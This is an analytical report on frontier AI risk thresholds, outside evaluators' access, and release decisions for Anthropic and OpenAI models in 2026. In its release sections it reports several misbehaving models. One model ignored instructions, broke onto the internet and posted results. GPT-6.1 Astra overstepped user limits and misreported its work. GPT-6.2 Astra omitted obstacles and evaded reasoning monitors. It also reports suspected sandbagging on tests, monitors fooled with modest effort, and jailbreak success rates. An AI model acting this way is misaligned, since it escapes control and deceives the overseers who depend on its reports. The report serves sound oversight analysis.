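Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the risk report and some results from its monitoring for faster research. It also shared capability index results and examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes in correspondence. METR could also draw on material from an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, including passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

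METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. But it did not think the report showed this, and would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research.

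Anthropic could not have relied on the second of these reasons, because no developer has months of public use to review before a release. METR's tests are also less useful for newer models, since its time horizon estimates became unreliable above 16 hours. A survey as weak as this one would therefore leave more doubt about a model released in late 2026.

METR also questioned the threshold, because progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the research direction and AI did the rest. It was therefore "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, but it found no explicit argument for this.

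The review led to some corrections. METR expected Anthropic to make the missing answer clear and to say that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, a word the report had left out. METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one that took these changes into account, and recommended reading the first.

### The majority rule for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic had also relied on a survey for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The model counted as below the threshold if most of those surveyed thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive.

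Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that a model could pass this test and still be above the threshold. In a survey of 16 people, the first condition would still hold if seven said the model could do the job. Greenblatt argued that if even a quarter of the employees thought so, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that they were right. A majority vote is a reasonable way to find a group's best guess, but ruling something out requires much more agreement.

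Like METR, he accepted the verdict but criticized the argument for it. He thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, partly because of METR's time horizons and partly because he assumed the model was not a big jump from earlier ones. He suggested adding tasks that take a person a week or two, surveying only people who had used the model for longer than that, and publishing the exact questions.

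Anthropic was stricter with Opus 4.6. Eleven of the 16 employees answered "unlikely" at first, enough to satisfy the first half of the old rule, but the company still followed up with the other five. Anthropic would have done better to decide beforehand how many dissenting answers would change the verdict.

### Claude Opus 5 and 5.5: no doubling yet

In July 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 5 met neither condition of its newer threshold, which are replacing the research staff and doubling the pace of AI progress. The company found the model about as capable of AI research as Claude Mythos 5 and "not close" to substituting for its research scientists and engineers.

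Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 that September because it saw no sustained doubling. The system card's estimate of 1.5 times or more doesn't rule out two, so Anthropic also had to judge whether the faster pace would last and how much of it was due to AI. In its August risk report, the company had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

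An increase of 1.5% in METR's estimate, from 1.97 to two, would have reversed this verdict, and the estimate's uncertainty was far larger than that. A company this close to a threshold can say it hasn't shown that the threshold was crossed, but it can't claim to have ruled that out.

Anthropic also judges some models by comparing them with other models. It determined that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold because it scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This method is efficient, and it is sound if the verdict on the stronger model is right. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, the comparison gives no reassurance about Sonnet 5, and the verdict on Opus 5 would also be in doubt.

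The method doesn't work for the doubling condition, which concerns the pace of progress rather than the ability of any one model. A company can release a weaker model while a stronger one that it uses internally is speeding up its research. This may explain how Anthropic could judge in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, and also determine that the company had met it because of what it expected from future models.

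### GPT-6.2 Astra: High, with Sol below

In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High level for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released publicly, though the company's wording does not rule out that an unreleased model reached it earlier. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting the result.

OpenAI assesses this level with a set of research tests, which its system card lists separately from results it calls informational. GPT-6 Astra had fallen short of High on the debugging test. The verdict on Sol is consistent with that result, since Artificial Analysis rates the two models equally on its general index.

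The High threshold is help worth roughly one mid-career assistant per researcher, and an October survey of OpenAI's own staff offers a rough check on whether it has been crossed. The survey asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of ten would give up four people, six people with agents are worth about as much to it as ten without. Each of the six then has help worth two-thirds of a colleague, which is not far below the threshold. The survey wasn't specifically about GPT-6.2 Astra, and people may not know what they would really give up.

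Other figures from the same research are less favorable. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A mid-career engineer would be expected to do both. A model's average score across many kinds of work can reach the High level even if the model is a poor assistant for some of them.

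Lower scores on the research tests, or evidence that Astra had cheated on them, could have reversed the verdict on Astra. Deliberate underperformance would not have, because a model that reaches High while holding back must be at least that capable. Underperformance matters a great deal for Sol, since hidden ability could mean that Sol belongs at High too. A mistake about Sol would also do more harm, because OpenAI would have released a model without precautions it needs, whereas overrating Astra would have led to some unnecessary safeguards.

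The same card shows that a lower score doesn't have to change a model's classification. According to Mowshowitz, results on the tests for High biological capability fell slightly from the previous model's, but OpenAI kept both new models at High. He suspected that the models might have recognized the tests or held back.

### Gemini 4 Argon: not reached

According to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both critical capability levels for AI research (acceleration and automation) as "not reached". FutureSearch adds that Google DeepMind was still well short of its early-warning alert thresholds in October 2026.

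This may be the strongest of the "not crossed" verdicts, because a model that stays below an alert threshold is further from danger than one that has merely not reached the level itself. This depends on where Google DeepMind set the alerts and whether its testing brought out the model's best performance.

A score above an alert threshold would have called for a closer look, but only evidence of a substantial speed-up or full automation would have reversed the verdict. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that the company will report crossing one of its AI research thresholds by the end of 2027.

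### The access outsiders get

An outside reviewer can check a company's verdict only as far as the company allows. METR's review of the February risk report began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic shared the non-public documents, and METR delivered its final text on 27 April. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. METR wants future reviews to allow redactions but not a veto.

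Outside reviews have ranged from a few days to several months:

| Reviewer | Subject | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra's alignment | The model, before release | Three days |
| METR and Redwood Research | The attack on Hugging Face | Transcripts, at OpenAI's offices | Six days |
| METR | Anthropic's February risk report | Internal documents, questions to staff | Just over seven weeks |
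| Apollo Research | Whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against it | Unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, researchers | Four months planned |

Some problems are visible only from inside a company. METR (2026) reports two results that a test of the finished model could not have shown. One of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

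METR also compared companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions named in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the main evidence.

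The government institutes mostly test models and safeguards. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute examined the model's alignment and how well its behavior can be monitored. In August 2024, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provide for access to major new models before and after release. Such tests can uncover a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, but METR's reviews are better suited to checking a company's verdict on AI research, because METR goes through the company's argument claim by claim and uses internal evidence.

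More access won't solve every problem for outside evaluators. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about other settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Outsiders and the company's own staff both face this difficulty.

### Embedded evaluators since September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. At the end of the month, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI joined them in a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

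Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Faculty is a poor choice, however good its researchers are.

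By mid-October, six METR researchers also had employee-level access at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks have teams of them. Inside access has another limit, since Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's October estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up.

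The main dispute has been over evaluators' right to publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to two people familiar with the talks, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking on 5 October to keep strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

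Companies legitimately worry that an outside evaluator could take their methods to a competitor. One proposal would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. But the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains its models, may be the ones a reviewer needs to judge the risk.

In October, OpenAI also fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to.

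OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz calls the four groups good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Each group gets the access OpenAI thinks its assessment needs, which is narrower than an employee's.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will also cover questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

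The agreements came a day before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, too late for the new assessors to check the verdict on that model beforehand. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so an outside check of OpenAI's High verdict on AI research would need a separate agreement.

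## Deciding whether and how to release

Whether a model crosses a risk threshold is only one part of a release decision. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, although it had determined that the model crossed a threshold in all three of the company's risk areas. Seven weeks earlier, it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how that model behaved.

What a developer must do when a model crosses a threshold depends on its framework. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that some frameworks, such as Meta's from 2025, call for withholding the model or stopping its development. Others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 editions, require stronger safeguards at each successive threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment at the High level, and also during development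 at the Critical level. Under such a framework, a developer can release a very capable model if it judges the safeguards good enough, so tests of the safeguards matter as much as tests of the model.

### The options, from widest to narrowest

| Form of release | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Anyone who signs up or pays, with the developer's usual safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 |
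| Release with added safeguards | The same people, but the developer blocks or monitors more of what they do | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Two versions of one model | The public gets strict safeguards, and approved users get fewer | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| Staged access | A small group first, then larger ones | GPT-6 Astra |
| Vetted partners only | Organizations that the developer has selected | Claude Mythos Preview |
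| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | The OpenAI model that resolved the unit distance conjecture |
| No release | Nobody outside the company, after it cancels a launch | GPT-6.1 Astra |

Developers often combine these options. OpenAI used both added safeguards and staged access for GPT-6 Astra, and limited some of its functions to a small group. The last two rows can also overlap, because a company that cancels a launch may let its staff keep using the model.

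All of these options depend on the model running on computers the developer controls, so the developer can change the safeguards later or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't take them back.

Staged access can reveal problems that are too rare to show up in tests. If something goes wrong in one session out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of including a case, while a preview with 300,000 sessions has about a 95% chance. The preview helps only if the developer monitors it and the first users resemble the later ones.

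### Internal use as a deployment decision

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. In the research stage, the model runs in isolated environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, which can give it access to real code and data long before customers use it.

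A model can affect outsiders even before release. The OpenAI model that resolved the unit distance conjecture ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new airplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

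Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that OpenAI took a model offline to build new safeguards. One employee thought it was a good sign that the company had given up a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own work. Internal use also has commercial value, so the people who decide on it have some of the same reasons to hurry as those who decide on a public launch.

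Transformer describes other dangers that don't require a release. Researchers often work with helpful-only versions, which a malicious employee could misuse or an intruder could steal. A model that writes research code could also quietly distort experiments, including ones that test its successor. The AI research thresholds address the risk that AI progress outruns people's ability to check it, which could happen entirely inside a company.

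Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about public releases, and Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack formal procedures for these decisions. This makes OpenAI's description of its stages useful, though it was published only in November 2026.

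### Claude Mythos Preview: partners only

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. In the system card, Anthropic attributes this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". The most important increase was in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in essentially all important software.

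Anthropic instead gave the model to selected partners in a program called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws first. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. The program later grew to several hundred infrastructure organizations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

The newsletter Hybrid Horizons points out that Anthropic explicitly said its safety framework did not require this restriction, and that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based its most restrictive release of the year on a judgment about cyber risk, for which its framework has no threshold. A reader who looked only at the threshold results would have expected an ordinary launch.

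### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with different safeguards

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards.

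If classifiers flag a request to Fable, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company also said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly".

Conservative tuning produces many false alarms because malicious requests are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers trigger in 5% of all sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions, 5,000 would trigger the classifiers and at most 10 of those would be malicious, so at least 99.8% of the alarms would be false. These false alarms mostly affect users with legitimate questions about biology or security, though they still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

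The classifiers cover biology, cybersecurity and the development of frontier AI models. For frontier AI development, Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable's answers without telling the user, for example by modifying prompts. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism, it reversed the plan within 48 hours and made the fallback to Opus 4.8 visible, as Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

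Anthropic's original reason for hiding the safeguard was that people can test a visible one until they find a way around it, so a visible one has to block more requests to be equally effective. The company acknowledged that the visible version would cause more false alarms. The visible version was still the better choice, because users who don't know whether a safeguard has altered an answer can't rely on any answer in that field.

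Fable 5 was suspended after its launch, so even a general release isn't necessarily final. Customers who build a product on a newly released model need their own fallback.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: limited and staged access

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the US government's request. The models had reached the High level in cybersecurity and biology, which by itself would still have allowed a public release with sufficient safeguards.

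GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse and against unauthorized actions by the model itself.

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, a limited number of organizations in its Daybreak program got access first. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later.

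The results for Astra's safeguards explain why OpenAI didn't rely on refusals alone. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since some methods work repeatedly and others never do, but persistence clearly helps. OpenAI also uses classifiers, looks for abuse afterward, and has the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky.

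OpenAI warned that these layers of safeguards could also slow, pause or stop ordinary customers' legitimate work, even when it has no obvious connection to security. When the monitor for unauthorized behavior pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. A company that runs agents overnight through the API may find that one of them stopped hours earlier. Benchmark scores don't include such failures if the tester turned the safeguards off.

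### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, it was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It could continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done.

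CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, where a lazy model is one that gives up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy.

Training that rewards completed tasks can raise a model's automation score while worsening its alignment, which makes it less safe to release. For example, an agent that can't open a file it needs may fail a benchmark task if it stops to ask for help, because there is no user to answer. If it gets the file another way, it may pass the task but break a rule that the benchmark doesn't check.

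### GPT-6.2 Astra: released at High for AI self-improvement

OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical in cybersecurity and at High in AI self-improvement and in biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with additional monitoring and alignment checks but doubts that they would be enough "if it mattered most".

OpenAI's own findings support his doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had already been harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Monitoring can still catch dangerous actions, but OpenAI is relying on it more while part of it becomes less dependable.

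A release at three elevated levels also raises the question of total risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks usually have developers decide whether each risk is acceptable on its own, often without a method for judging the total. If a developer accepted a 1% chance of serious harm in each of three independent areas, the chance of harm in at least one would be almost 3%. The developer may find that acceptable too, but it should make that decision explicitly.

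### Which results changed the form of release

| Model | Deciding evidence | Form of release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws | Vetted partners only |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Cyber and biological risks, and safeguards that Anthropic considered sufficient | Strict public version, and a partner version with fewer safeguards; Fable suspended after launch |
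| GPT-5.6 | A request from the US government, with the models treated as High in cybersecurity and biology | Limited preview |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Critical in cybersecurity | Staged access, with advanced cyber functions for testers only |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | Worse at staying within its authority and reporting its work | No release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | High for AI self-improvement, Critical in cybersecurity, and alignment results mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's | Release to paying customers with added monitoring |

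In most of these cases, cyber, biological or alignment findings determined who could use the model and for what. No developer restricted a model because of a high score on a general coding, office work or reasoning test. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result started an argument about general intelligence, but OpenAI restricted the model's cyber functions.

Coding scores also didn't determine which models reached a threshold. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, but only Astra reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI used the FrontierCode result to present Sol as the cheaper choice for everyday work.

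General abilities still influence releases indirectly. A model that can understand a large codebase and work on it for hours is better at finding flaws in that code, so progress in software engineering can later lead to a cyber finding. GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence on difficult tasks was useful to customers but was also related to the behavior that stopped its release.

Two cases don't fit this pattern well. Fable 5's limits on frontier AI development apply directly to the abilities that tests of AI research measure, without an intermediate cyber or biological finding. The limits may be partly commercial. Mowshowitz considers it legitimate for Anthropic not to want rivals to use its model to build their own, whether for competitive reasons or out of concern that they would be less careful. For GPT-6.2 Astra, tests of research and engineering led directly to a High verdict on self-improvement,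 which called for safeguards but didn't prevent a broad release.

The quality of the safeguards mattered as much as the model's abilities. Anthropic expanded access to Mythos-class models from a few partners to the public in about two months. The models hadn't become less dangerous, but Anthropic now had classifiers it was willing to rely on. For a buyer waiting for a restricted model, progress on safeguards is therefore a better guide to when it will become available than the next benchmark score.

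These six cases come from two companies and include most of their best-known restrictions, so they can't show how often developers find a problem and release a model unchanged. The stated reasons also come mainly from the companies, which may prefer to attribute a delay to safety when the model was also too expensive or not good enough to sell.

### Competition and the dropped pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It reasoned that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. In its view, others would still build dangerous models, and the careful company would have less influence on how they built them.

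This argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and would cause the same harm anyway. If no rival has a comparable model, the argument is weaker, because two months of restricted access give defenders two months to repair their software. The argument also sets no limit on what a company can release, since almost any company can point to a less careful competitor.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public within about two months of dropping the pledge, so it was still willing to give up sales. But it didn't pause development of models of this class, and by June it was selling one to the public at twice the price of its Opus models. TechCentral.ie reported that the company was also preparing for a possible stock market listing at that time and calling for a global, synchronized way to slow frontier AI development. The call fits its reason for dropping the pledge, because a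 slowdown that binds everyone doesn't give the least careful company an advantage.

OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop some work without waiting for its rivals. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer. But these were short interruptions in response to a specific failure, and OpenAI resumed when it had new controls, so they aren't evidence that a company would stop for a year while its competitors continued.

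OpenAI also faced visible competition when it launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, as Google had released a strong Gemini model in November. Malay Mail's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief of applications, confirmed that the company had issued a "red alert" about Google but denied that this had sped up the release. Outsiders can't check the denial without the original schedule.

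### Pro versions without published safety tests

The December launch included GPT-5.2 Pro, a slower and more expensive version for difficult work. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) complained in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that OpenAI had published no safety tests for GPT-5.2 Pro, or for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. The GPT-5.4 system card covered only the Thinking version. OpenAI did publish capability benchmarks for GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

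They had noticed the problem by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the Thinking version. The Pro version did unexpectedly well. On questions about scientific figures, it performed about as well without tools as Claude Opus 4.6 did with them. They estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best available model for some biology tasks with potential for misuse for at least two months.

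Readers soon corrected part of the complaint. The practice went back at least to o3-pro in 2025, and the Pro versions are probably not separate models. They seem to run the Thinking model several times on the same question and select the best answer. Mahajan and the co-author accepted the correction and edited the post. Since the practice wasn't new, the missing tests aren't good evidence that OpenAI rushed GPT-5.2 Pro because of Google.

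OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the post directly, but one commenter inferred its position from what it had said about o3-pro. On this reading, if safety tests show that the underlying model is safe even in a harness built by an attacker, then it should also be safe in OpenAI's own harness. This reasoning is valid if the tests used a harness at least as good as the Pro version's. Otherwise, the tests could underestimate what a paying customer can get from the model.

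OpenAI had recognized this possibility with GPT-5. It also tested the Pro version on biology because, according to the system card, running several attempts in parallel could improve performance on some evaluations, and the Thinking model was close to the High threshold in biology. That is a sensible rule, and every system card could easily state whether it applied and why.

Mahajan and a co-author thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's classifiers also protect it. They pointed out a gap in the public evidence, and OpenAI may have run unpublished internal tests. But the product OpenAI advertised was stronger than the one in its published safety tests, so those tests are a poor basis for ruling out that the product has a given ability.

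### Whether tests only justify decisions already made

In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta makes the broader accusation that the company's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If he is right, release tests might serve mainly to justify launches management has already decided on.

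OpenAI's cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the strong form of this charge. OpenAI had a target date and a model that was better at complex tasks, but it cancelled the launch because of test results. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is also good evidence, since its own policy would have allowed a general release. Both companies gave up revenue, at least for a while.

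The cost to OpenAI was limited, however, because it could still sell GPT-6 Astra and also offered GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model of the same generation. Shelving a model is much harder for a company that has nothing else to sell or whose rival has just taken the lead. The restricted releases also brought their developers some commercial benefits, including close relationships with large customers and publicity about the models' power.

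Developers set the standards for release, run most of the tests and decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, so they can change their standards without anyone noticing. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have reported its work much better than GPT-6.1 Astra did, and it may have stayed within its authority more reliably.

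OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. They could make release decisions easier to check. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases come from mature technologies and can't rule out unknown risks, so they may create a false sense of safety. They would still be an improvement if the developer wrote down before testing which results would stop the release. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the most informative evidence would be a comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests of scope and honest reporting, along with the pass mark OpenAI used for each test.
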